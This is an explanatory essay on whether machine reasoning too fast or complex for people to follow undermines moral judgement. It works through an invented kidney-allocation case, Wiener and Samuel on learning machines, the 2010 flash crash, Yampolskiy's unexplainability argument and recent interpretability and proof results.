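# Machine reasoning too fast or complex to follow, and whether it undermines human moral judgement

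## What makes machine reasoning hard to follow

Machine reasoning is a loose term for the computation by which a computer program turns the information it receives into a ranking, recommendation or decision, whether or not that counts as thinking. In modern artificial intelligence, this computation can take billions of steps and finish in under a second, and the engineers who built a system often cannot explain why it produced one output rather than another. Lenders, courts and hospitals already use computer systems in making decisions that people ordinarily judge as right or wrong.

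Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether people can still make moral judgements when they cannot follow a machine's reasoning. Some hold that whoever makes a decision owes the people it affects reasons they can understand. Others answer that a good record of results is enough, that human minds are no easier to understand, or that researchers will learn to interpret the machines' reasoning. Each position depends on what it means to "follow" a process, and the word has several meanings.

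### One kidney, two patients

In an invented case, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Anna and Ben, who could both receive it. Anna is 34 and has waited two years, while Ben is 58 and has waited six. The hospital's computer system processes several hundred facts from each patient's record and ranks Anna first. The doctors can see the records and the ranking, but they cannot follow how the system got from one to the other, and the kidney will be unusable within hours.

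Algorithms already help match kidneys with patients, because the full problem is too complex for any person to solve. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, report that roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney, and that most kidney exchanges choose among them by medical compatibility, age, health, organ quality and time on the list. These criteria are disputed, since many people in their surveys also wanted to count factors such as a patient's number of dependents or record of violent crime. Doctors who choose without an algorithm may not have time to deliberate. One surgeon told them of being woken at 3 a.m. with a few minutes to choose a recipient and no time to look at the charts.

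### How a trained model produces an output

A programmer writes the rule in an ordinary program. A simple program for ranking kidney patients might give one point for each year of waiting and five for a close tissue match, and anyone who read it could work out why Anna came first. The system in the invented hospital is a trained model, so its rule came from training rather than from a programmer.

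Such a model first turns every fact in the record into a number. It multiplies each number by a weight, which sets how much that fact counts and in which direction, and adds up the products. With two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ and weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the sum is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. The perceptron, a design from 1958, outputs one if the sum exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. A modern neural network contains thousands or millions of such units in layers. The results from one layer, after a small adjustment, become the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives a score. A number deep in the network may represent a mixture of age, blood chemistry and waiting time that has no name in medicine.

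The weights start as random numbers, and a training program then adjusts them. It runs the model on past cases, such as twenty years of transplants whose outcomes the hospital knows, and measures how far each score was from the actual outcome. It then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats the process many times. Engineers choose the past cases, the measure of error and the arrangement of the layers, and the weights result from those choices without anyone picking them. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says, "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge." Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the strategies that its model Claude learns in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". If the doctors asked an engineer for the rule that put Anna first,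 the engineer could give them the file of weights, but they would not find the rule by reading it.

### Kinds of opacity

Philosophers call a process opaque to a person who does not know the steps that matter in it. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three causes of opacity: secrecy on the part of companies or states, a lack of technical training among the people affected, and the nature and scale of machine learning itself. All three could be present in the kidney case. The vendor may refuse to disclose its model, and the doctors could not read it if the vendor did. A court order would deal with the secrecy, and a hired expert with the lack of training. But even the vendor's own engineers, who have full access and the necessary skills, cannot follow how the model reaches its results. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number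 of variables and the scale on which human beings reason.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definitions of opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008), with scientific simulations in mind. A process is opaque to a person X at a time *t* exactly when X does not know all of its relevant elements at *t*. It is *essentially* opaque to X when X could never know all of them, given the kind of thinker X is.

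Plain opacity is common. *Computer Simulations in Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of bookbinding, which is opaque to most readers, though they could presumably learn how it works in an afternoon. Calling a process essentially opaque is a much stronger claim, because it means that no amount of study would make the process transparent to any thinker of a given kind. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, adds that both sorts of opacity come in degrees. Two doctors may know different amounts about the same system, and one doctor may learn more about it over time, so a person can understand a system more or less well even when full knowledge is out of reach.

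Whether a system is essentially opaque depends on which of its elements are "relevant", and Humphreys says only that this will depend on the kind of process. If every multiplication inside the kidney system is relevant, the system is essentially opaque to human beings. If only the facts about Anna and Ben that made a difference to the ranking are relevant, it may not be. An argument from essential opacity to a moral conclusion therefore has to show first which elements a person needs to know in order to judge. The source of opacity is also disputed. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in machine learning does not arise from the limits of the person. If so, a more capable judge would be no better off.

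### Scale and speed

Suppose that the kidney system performs ten billion multiplications to produce one ranking. This is not an extravagant figure, given that Anthropic counts "billions of computations" for every word Claude writes. A clerk who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would need ten billion seconds. A year has about 31.56 million seconds, and

10,000,000,000 ÷ 31,560,000 ≈ 317 years.

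A person doing one multiplication a second, eight hours a day, would take about 950 years to do ten billion multiplications. A chip that performs a trillion multiplications a second does them in a hundredth of a second.

If the work divided evenly, 317 clerks could finish it in a year. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes a partial precedent from the French Revolution, when Gaspard de Prony organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables by hand. Each worker needed to understand only one step, while a master mathematician could in principle check the whole. The 317 clerks could confirm that the machine multiplied correctly, which was not in doubt, but nobody could fill the master mathematician's role, because the weights follow no plan that anybody drew up.

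Speed is a separate problem from scale, though writers often conflate the two. Humphreys describes the computations in most simulations as "so fast and so complex" that no group of people could reproduce or understand them. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that a program's size, rather than its speed, makes checking it infeasible. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to watch, but a programmer can understand it by reading the log afterwards.

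This seems right about understanding, but speed still affects whether anyone can step in before a decision takes effect. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this worry about machines as early as 1960. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) stresses that neither users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. An audit that explained the ranking the next month would help the hospital, but it would come too late for Ben, because the kidney went to Anna the same night.

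### Following every step and understanding the process

A person who had followed all ten billion steps would not necessarily understand the ranking. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg to explain why. Weinberg observed that if a computer tracked every molecule in a glass of water, the result would be "a mountain of computer tape", and it is hard to see how anyone would find the turbulence or the temperature in it. A reader of the tape could know where every molecule went without knowing whether the water was hot, which a thermometer would show at once.

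The same can hold for a trained model, at least a small one. Researchers at OpenAI trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then studied how the models close quotation marks in Python code, where text that opens with a single mark must close with a single one, and likewise for double marks. They cut the model down to the smallest part that could still do this, and in the most readable models only a handful of connections remained. These connections register which mark opened the text and copy it at the end. The model could still do the task when the researchers removed everything else, and it failed when they deleted those few connections, which is good evidence that this one-sentence explanation is accurate.

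A short explanation of a simple skill is not evidence that a kidney ranking has an equally short one. OpenAI obtained only partial explanations for somewhat harder skills. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the paper on the method, reports that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge. A ranking that depends on several hundred facts in combination might have no summary much shorter than the computation. The number of steps doesn't determine whether a shorter summary exists, so each case has to be checked.

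Creel describes more exactly what a person may be missing. Someone can know the *algorithm*, which is the general rule that turns inputs into outputs, the *code*, which is how the program as written carries out that rule, or the *run*, which is what happened on one occasion with a particular machine and data. A person can know any one of these without the others. Cosmologists were all familiar with the calculation they intended, but their field had not noticed errors in the code until the same model was run through two standard software packages and the results were compared. Cosmic rays can corrupt the data of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, and studying the algorithm or code would not reveal that this had happened.

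With a neural network, the gap is usually in understanding the rule that training produced. An engineer can read the code and, given time, trace every number in the run, and still not know that rule. The doctors lack this knowledge when they ask why the system prefers patients like Anna. Ben might have a simpler complaint, such as a laboratory entering one of his blood values in the wrong unit. He would then need to know about the run, and someone could find the error without understanding the rule.

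### Reasons, and what there is to judge

When the doctors ask why Anna came first, they may be asking for a justifying reason or a motivating reason. A justifying reason counts in favour of a decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the one somebody acted on in making the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, the British finance minister, who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce obesity in children, which is a justifying reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might bring it in because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, though the tax could still be a good one.

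It is doubtful that a machine acts for reasons in the full sense, so its "motivating reason" can only mean the facts in the two records that made the difference to the ranking. If Anna's tissue is the closer match, the kidney would probably last longer in her. This is a justifying reason, and the doctors can find it in her chart without the system's help. If her postcode tipped the ranking, because patients from wealthy districts lived longer in the training data, the motivating reason is bad, although the ranking may be correct. Or the system might have picked up a pattern across forty blood values that does predict whether a body will reject a kidney, but that no doctor has noticed. The fact that drove the ranking then also justifies it, but the doctors cannot see it. They cannot tell these three situations apart.

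The case of the unknown pattern raises a difficulty older than computers. The philosopher Judith Thomson imagined a person who comes home and flips a light switch which, by a coincidence nobody could foresee, badly burns a neighbour. The person ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but flipping it is permissible given what the person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the second verdict bears more closely on merit and blame. Likewise, it might be that the kidney should go to Anna given all the facts about rejection, but that a surgeon who knows only the charts would be blameless in giving it to Ben.

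It therefore helps to distinguish judging a decision from judging the system or the people behind it. Justifying reasons bear directly on the decision to give the kidney to Anna rather than Ben, and an outsider with both charts can at least begin to assess it. Judging the system or the people involves asking whether the ranking depended on postcodes, whether the vendor checked for that, and whether the doctors had grounds for trusting the result. Motivating reasons matter a great deal here, as does what each person knew at the time, and a careless vendor is still at fault even if the decision was sound.

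The third is the policy of using the system. A hospital can judge this policy partly by comparing results over hundreds of patients with what surgeons achieve without the system. For that comparison, it doesn't need to know why any one patient came first. The policy might be good even if the system was wrong about Anna and Ben. It might also save more lives than the surgeons do but still wrong Ben, if the hospital owes him an explanation that nobody can give.

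## The claim that machines will reason beyond human understanding

Two arguments support the claim that people will be unable to judge machine reasoning. The argument from speed is that people could understand what a machine is doing, but only after it is too late to change the outcome. The argument from complexity is that no accurate account of some machine reasoning is short enough for a person to understand, however long they study it. The two problems need different remedies. A way of keeping the kidney usable for another month would solve the doctors' problem with Anna and Ben if the problem is speed, but would not help if it is complexity.

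### The argument from speed

Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine can produce things its makers did not put in. Many people assumed the opposite, and concluded that the makers could always step in and correct it. Wiener pointed to programs that learned to play checkers. Such a program paused from time to time to review its past games and change how much weight it gave each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen the features but not the final weights, and no longer knew what many of the moves were for.

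Wiener's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning machine can reach results by steps that its designer did not foresee and does not understand.
2. People may come to understand those steps eventually, but perhaps only long after the machine has finished.
3. To prevent harm, someone must understand enough of what the machine is doing to know that it needs stopping, while there is still time to stop it.
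4. So when the machine finishes first and nobody can undo its effects, human criticism comes too late to prevent the harm.

In step 2, Wiener conceded that people might in principle be able to comprehend, "sooner or later", the behaviour of any machine they build. His concern was that this could take years or generations. In support of step 3, he described locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to press it.

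Criticism comes too late if a person needs longer to notice a problem, understand it and act than the machine's effects take to become irreversible. The machine does not have to be fast in absolute terms. One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. Unsold bottles bankrupt the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

This argument is about control, and it does not rule out judging a decision afterwards. A late audit of the kidney ranking could not help Ben, but the hospital could still blame the vendor and protect the next patient. Late judgement is much less useful if the machine has since changed. A hospital that retrained its model every month could end up auditing a model it no longer used. Wiener saw this problem in automated warfare, where he expected techniques to change so fast that experience would be out of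 date by the time anyone had gathered enough of it.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will and, apart from the occasional malfunction, produces only what someone put into it. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

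Wiener's argument would still stand even if Samuel is right about all of this, because none of its steps requires a machine with a will of its own. A programmer can write every rule in a program and still fail to foresee their combined effect, as happens when he loses to his own checkers program. Samuel's reply works better against the idea that a machine could take the blame. If the only intentions behind the kidney system belong to the people who chose its training cases and its measure of error, the hospital and the vendor cannot pass their responsibility on to the software.

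Samuel came to think that events had proved him right. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981), he called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought it ironic that Wiener had not lived to see how much good computers did. He added that Wiener, writing in 1952, could not have foreseen how much faster and more complex computers would become. But Samuel was himself writing before computers traded shares with one another on a large scale.

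### Trading at machine speed

On 6 May 2010 US share prices, already down on the day, fell a further 5 or 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their joint findings on this "flash crash" on 30 September. They gave a central role to one investor's automated program, which was selling 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Other programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. Researchers still dispute how much the large sale contributed. The timing fits Wiener's second step well, since investigators took nearly five months to explain events that lasted less than an hour.

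*Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Neil Johnson and colleagues, 2013) counted 18,520 crashes and spikes in the prices of individual shares between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In each one, the price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds. The paper cites about 650 milliseconds as the time a chess grandmaster needs just to realise that her king is in danger. No trader could have noticed one of these events, worked out its cause and stopped it. However, the count is poor evidence of serious harm, because a move of less than 1% could qualify.

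### Rules, halts and delays

Wiener advised people to judge the machine before starting it. If they cannot interfere once it is running, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire". The selling program of 2010 shows how this could work. Its instructions were to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. A reader can see the danger from the instructions alone. In a panic more contracts change hands, so the program sells faster, and it keeps selling however far the price drops.

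That was possible because the rule fitted into a sentence. When training produces the rule, people can inspect only what went into the training, such as the past cases and the measure of error, and that measure may poorly reflect what they want. Wiener imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games. If the game's scoring differs from what the country wants, the machine might win on points in a way that destroys the country. Judging rules in advance is therefore a good answer to the argument from speed only if the argument from complexity fails, or if testing can replace reading the rule.

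Step 3 is too strong as it stands, because a person can arrange for a machine to stop without understanding what it is doing at the time. At 2:45 p.m. on the day of the flash crash, for example, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the falling futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Nobody understood the crash during those five seconds, but the halt did not require it, because people had already decided what size of disturbance should trigger a stop.

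A halt of this kind works only if the harm shows up as something measurable and stopping is safe. Plunging prices are easy to detect, but a kidney ranking that favoured rich districts would trigger no alarm, and a car at full speed on a motorway cannot safely switch itself off. The halt in 2010 did not protect everyone, because many shares went on falling, a few of them to a cent. That evening the exchanges cancelled trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash. This in effect made *M* longer, which a hospital cannot do after a transplant.

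Forced delays also lengthen *M*, if they are long enough. IEX, a US stock exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the advantage of the fastest trading programs but is too short for a person to act. A hospital with several hours to place a kidney could require half an hour of review.

In war, people sometimes review a machine's output only briefly, even when the system would allow them more time. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied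 using artificial intelligence to identify militants and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

If the report is accurate, the speed of the computer does not explain the 20 seconds. Twenty officers could have divided 37,000 names among themselves, spent ten minutes on each, and finished in about 39 eight-hour days. Ten minutes might still be too little for a decision to kill someone, but commanders could have chosen to allow that long, or to mark fewer people. They set *M* in the inequality themselves. The argument from speed is strongest where nobody can slow the process without defeating its purpose, as in shooting down an incoming missile, and such cases are rarer than one might expect from the speed of computers.

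### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, credited Wiener with foreseeing a problem that Weizenbaum believed had already arrived. His argument differs from Wiener's because more time would not help in his examples. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) begins with programs that rest on a stated theory. Unless there was a programming error, a user who doubted an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, was disagreeing with a particular mathematical theory and could look it up. Many government and military programs rested on no theory. Teams had patched them together over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the programs came into use. No person or small group understood them any longer. His examples included the systems that selected targets in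 Vietnam.

Weizenbaum concluded that people were making decisions by rules nobody knew explicitly, and that nobody dared to change those rules because any large change might break the whole system. He then made a much stronger claim, that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", leaving neither right nor wrong and nothing to disagree with. His father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine its author, infer the author's values, and accept or reject them. He thought the Pentagon's systems had no author in this sense.

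The stronger claim does not follow. A person who learned that a system had picked out a village full of children could condemn the bombing without knowing how the system chose it. Someone also ordered the system, and someone decided to act on its output. Weizenbaum himself held, later in the same article, that computer scientists are responsible for what they do and must not treat the technology as inevitable. His argument is stronger when applied to criticism of a policy. A citizen who wants to object to a targeting policy before the next village is bombed needs to know what the policy is. If the only statement of it is a program that nobody understands, the citizen has nothing definite to object to.

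One reply is that these problems come from bad workmanship. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, an article on computer simulations, attributes their opacity to developers who neglect good software practice, not to the limits of the human mind. This neglect builds up "technical debt", the extra work later needed to deal with code that is hard to maintain. The diagnosis closely fits Weizenbaum's patchworks, which would have been much easier to understand with better records, smaller components and regular testing.

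The reply is less convincing for trained models. Even if the vendor of the kidney system wrote flawless code, documented every line and kept its whole staff, its engineers would still not know what rule the model had learned. They could still reduce the opacity by recording where the training cases came from, leaving out inputs that nobody can justify, or using a simpler model where it does the job equally well. How much opacity would remain is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies a lot between tasks.

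Ronni Rosenberg, a student of Weizenbaum's, doubted that engineering could solve the underlying problem. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Rosenberg (1980) argued that incomprehensibility depends on who is trying to understand a system and for what purpose, and is not a property of the system itself. An airline's booking system may be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg was most interested in an earlier confusion, which arises when people reshape a problem to suit the computer and then forget that they did so. For example, a kidney program might rank patients by expected years of survival, in code that any student could read, but doctors who believed that it ranked them by medical need would still misunderstand the results.

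### Whether every decision has a short explanation

An argument that machines *will* reason beyond human understanding needs a more general basis than accidental causes such as poor practice and departed programmers. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, tried to provide one in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argues that advanced systems will make some decisions for which no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible, and that for some decisions, no human could completely understand a completely accurate explanation.

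Yampolskiy's main example is a system that decides mortgage applications using a hundred facts about each applicant. A complete explanation would list all hundred facts and every weight in the network, which would amount to a copy of the model. A useful explanation might give only the two most important facts. But the other 98 also contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He concludes that the explainer has to choose between accuracy and usefulness.

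To show that the problem is general, he treats explanation as a form of compression. A computer can store any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string of zeros and ones. There are 2ⁿ different strings of length *n*. The number of strings shorter than that, counting the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1,

which is one too few. For strings of length three, there are eight strings and only seven shorter ones. If every string had a shorter summary, at least two strings would share the same summary, and a reader could not tell which of them it stood for. So some strings have no shorter version that preserves everything. In fact fewer than one string in 500 can lose ten digits or more, whatever the method of compression.

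The theorem is correct, but it covers all possible strings, and nearly all of those look like random noise. A model that predicts new cases well has picked up some regularity in the old ones, so it is not a typical string. The theorem doesn't show how short a description that regularity makes possible. It also concerns summaries detailed enough to reconstruct the string exactly, which few people want when they ask why a bank refused a mortgage.

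A simplified mortgage system shows when a short explanation is enough. Suppose the system adds up points and approves anyone who reaches 50. One applicant gets 20 points for income and past defaults together, and the other 98 facts could add at most 15. Her total could not exceed 35, so an explanation that mentions only income and defaults leaves out nothing that could have changed the refusal. A second applicant gets 45 points for income and defaults, and the other facts could add or subtract up to 10. His total could be anything from 35 to 55, so the same short explanation would mislead him. Yampolskiy's compression argument is right about the second applicant but not the first, and it does not show that most decisions resemble the second. Neural networks do more than add points, so it is much harder to check whether the omitted facts could change a real network's decision, but the check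 must still be made for each decision.

Yampolskiy objects that a system restricted to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over the best one. *The Ethics of Deep Learning AI and the Epistemic Opacity Dilemma*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, similarly argues that the flexible way these systems learn makes them both useful and opaque. Vice's *Scientists Increasingly Can’t Explain How AI Works* quotes the computer scientist Jeff Clune, who thought black-box models "far and away better" for many tasks and suspected that the gap might never close. None of this establishes how much worse the explainable decisions would be in a particular case. A hospital might accept one more failed transplant in a thousand for a ranking that its doctors could follow, but refuse to accept fifty. People can make that moral choice without following the model.

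Yampolskiy also argues that because nobody has ever scored above 250 on an IQ test, a concept that required a higher IQ would be out of everyone's reach. This argument seems weak, because an IQ score compares people with one another and does not measure the difficulty of ideas. People who work together and write things down can also understand ideas that none of them could work out alone in their heads.

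### Explanations and the growth of models

In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (2022), Advait Sarkar gives a version of the complexity argument that doesn't depend on superhuman intelligence. He starts from the finding that too much information overwhelms people and defeats the purpose of an explanation. This limits how much an explanation can contain, but no such limit applies to the size of a model. If a person can take in a hundred numbers, an explanation of a model with a million weights can include one number for every 10,000 weights, while an explanation of a model with a trillion weights can include only one for every ten billion. Pictures can convey more than text, but for any given form of explanation, more is lost as the model grows.

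Training data presents a similar problem of size. Sarkar calculates that checking the labels on the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition, would take fifty people nearly 300 days at 30 seconds a picture. The text used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020, would occupy a thousand people for nearly four years. Researchers used ImageNet for years before anyone drew attention to the racist and sexist insults among its labels. Any reader would have recognised the insults at once, but the size of the collection had hidden them. The people who eventually found them did so without looking at all 14 million pictures, because they knew what they were looking for and the list of labels was much shorter than the collection.

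Sarkar concludes that explanation may never keep up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems. Knowing every small part of a model may be the wrong level of understanding, as in Weinberg's example of the glass of water. People also tolerate unexplained tools when little is at stake, such as autocomplete for search queries. Sarkar thinks explanation is essential in medicine and criminal justice, however, and he warns that the same large model may be used for both low-stakes and high-stakes tasks.

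The ratio of weights to words is also a poor measure of what an explanation leaves out. Two models of very different sizes could rank kidney patients by the same simple rule, and one sentence would explain both equally well. A larger model is harder to explain only to the extent that it uses its extra weights to draw distinctions that matter to the decision. Larger models often perform better, so they presumably draw some of these distinctions. Counting the weights doesn't show how many they draw, or whether Anna's case depended on one of them.

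### Moral problems too large for machines

The complexity argument pictures a machine that surveys everything relevant while people see a small part. For some moral problems, no machine could do this either. Imagine a health minister who can fund any combination of 30 programmes, and whose aim is to save the most lives. The programmes interact, because a dialysis clinic saves fewer people if the transplant service next door is also open. So the minister cannot simply score the programmes one by one and pick the best. The number of possible combinations, leaving out the empty one, is

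2³⁰ − 1 = 1,073,741,823.

Thirty programmes can be combined in about a billion ways. A person who considered one combination a second would need 34 years to get through them all. A computer that considered a trillion a second would finish in about a thousandth of a second, which looks like reasoning beyond human reach. The same computer would need 13 days for 60 programmes and about 40 billion years for 100, roughly three times the age of the universe.

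Computer scientists call a problem intractable when the work grows this steeply with its size. Faster chips hardly help, since one extra programme doubles the work. Better methods help only if the problem has structure they can exploit. If the value of each combination were unrelated to the value of any other, no method could guarantee the best choice without examining them all. Real budgets have plenty of structure, so a computer may find a very good answer quickly, but often by taking shortcuts, such as ruling out whole groups of options early or stopping when an answer seems good enough.

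The number of possibilities also explodes when an agent tries to trace the consequences of long plans, or to allow for what many other people will do in response. A machine that had to find the action with the best consequences in every case would therefore have to approximate, as people do, though its approximations might be far better. Critics could examine those approximations without following the whole computation, by asking which options the program discarded and what it counted as good enough. If it saved time by dropping every plan that kept a rural hospital open, a minister could understand that and object to it. The minister could also compare the machine's budget with a rival one and see which was expected to save more lives, although nobody could confirm that either was the best possible.

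### A five-page proof

Yampolskiy holds that the ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program, for example, could explain sacrificing its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. Since proofs can be too long for anyone to survey, he infers that explanations can be too. Mathematics is therefore a fair place to ask whether reasoning becomes harder to understand as ability grows, and results from late 2026 help answer that question.

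On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns operators, which are rules for moving every point of a space in a way that respects addition and scaling. When a globe spins, each point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is "invariant". Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a standard kind of space, must keep some smaller closed part of the space within itself in this way. By the 1980s they had found operators with no such part on Banach spaces, which are more general, but the Hilbert case stayed open. Anthropic's model Claude settled it by constructing an operator on a Hilbert space with no such part.

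The paper presenting Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is five pages long (Antipov, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*, 2026). According to Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved its presentation. A version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, passed three independent checkers. The mathematician Cătălin Badea then published a walkthrough for human readers.

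The auditors also had to make sure that the formal statement matched the famous problem, because a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement it is given. They unpacked the definitions to make sure that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces, since the answer for Banach spaces was already known. They also removed the word "closed", which makes the statement false, and confirmed that the proof then failed. People could make these judgements about what the result meant without knowing how Claude had found it.

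A result from the month before suggests the opposite. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge had released millions of lines of Lean code but no written paper. Reading the proof at twenty pages a day would take 34 years. Mathematicians or a later model may find a much shorter proof, but it is equally possible that none exists.

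Together, the two proofs are good evidence that greater ability does not always make a machine's results incomprehensible. Specialists had failed for decades to solve one of the problems, but they could read the answer in full once it was found. People can judge the construction without following the billions of computations that led Claude to it, just as they can judge a proof without knowing what went on in the mathematician's head. In the terms used for the kidney ranking, this proof is a justifying reason that is sufficient by itself, while the process that produced it remains opaque. The longer proof shows that the complexity argument does apply in some cases, where people can check that a result is correct but cannot follow the grounds for it.

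Two proofs are too few to show how often machine reasoning will be short enough to read, and mathematics is an unusually favourable case because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof and a program can test each step. A model might likewise give the doctors a one-page argument for choosing Anna. They could check its medical claims against the charts, but no proof checker could determine whether four more years of waiting should count for more than a closer tissue match.

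## The view that a decision needs reasons people can understand

Suppose that the hospital's system offers no argument for choosing Anna, not even one page. Many philosophers and lawyers think that something has then gone morally wrong, whichever patient should have had the kidney. Their case, in its simplest form, is an argument about judgement:

1. To judge whether a decision is justified, a person has to know the reasons for it.
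2. When a decision comes from a process too complex to follow, nobody can know the reasons for it.
3. So nobody can properly judge whether such a decision is justified.

The conclusion seems to follow, but "reasons" can mean two things. If it means justifying reasons, premise 2 is often false, since the doctors may find such reasons in the charts. If it means motivating reasons, the facts that determined the ranking, premise 2 is much more plausible, but premise 1 then needs a defence. The argument is invalid if it uses one meaning in premise 1 and the other in premise 2.

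### Judging an act without knowing the motive

The American moral philosophers Judith Thomson, who devised the case of the light switch, and T. M. Scanlon both argued that whether an act is permissible usually does not depend on the agent's reasons for doing it. Thomson considered a dying patient in terrible pain who wants an injection that will end the pain but also cause death. One traditional principle allows a doctor to give the injection in order to relieve the pain, but not in order to kill. Thomson thought it absurd that the patient's access to the drug should depend on the aim of the doctor on duty. If the injection is permissible, a doctor with bad motives may give it too, though people would rightly think worse of that doctor.

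Scanlon argued that motives seem to matter more than this because they reveal something about the agent, including how the agent is likely to behave next time. He also allowed exceptions, such as some cases of discrimination, in which the reason for treating someone worse is part of what makes the treatment wrong.

If Thomson and Scanlon are right, the doctors can judge the act of giving Anna the kidney largely from the two charts and the hospital's policy. Suppose her tissue is a much closer match than Ben's, and the policy rightly gives this great weight. She should then get the kidney even if the system ranked her above Ben because of her postcode. Opacity would hide that fault, so it hinders judgement of the system and the people responsible for it more than judgement of the decision.

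An investigator can assign blame, at least in part, without following the system's computation. The investigator can learn from the hospital's emails why it bought the system, and from the vendor's test records whether anyone checked if postcode affected its output.

But the conclusion has limits. If Anna and Ben have equally strong claims, the hospital may give the kidney to either. Tossing a coin would be fair, but choosing by postcode would wrong the patient from the poorer district. Both methods could favour Anna, so the doctors could not tell from the charts whether the hospital had wronged Ben. This looks like one of Scanlon's exceptions. The charts are also of little help if the reason that justifies the choice is a pattern in the blood values that no doctor has noticed.

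Lawyers disagree about the same premise. In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) quote two opponents, Sarid and Ben-Zvi, who hold that administrative law is concerned with what an official actually considered. People can ask an official about this, but they cannot ask a neural network. Slosser and Olsen reply that the law requires good legal grounds from the institution, and that the private motives of whoever signed the decision are irrelevant. An official can decide for an arbitrary reason and still reach a decision the law fully supports.

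This is persuasive about a single decision. But a hospital that only had to give good reasons could find some for almost any ranking. It could cite Anna's tissue match if she came first and Ben's six years of waiting if he did. Stated reasons restrain an institution only if it would have decided differently without them. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen, in *Justifiability and AI* (2026), therefore argue that an effective explanation should supply motivating reasons, and that the usual methods of explaining a model after the fact supply at most justifying ones. An outsider may not need the motivating reason to assess what happened to Anna and Ben, but knowing it would help them decide whether to trust the next ranking.

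### What institutions owe the people they decide about

Other versions of the view hold that an institution wrongs people when it imposes a decision on them without reasons they can understand. This claim does not depend on anyone being unable to judge. It is itself a moral judgement, and a person can reach it without following any of the computation.

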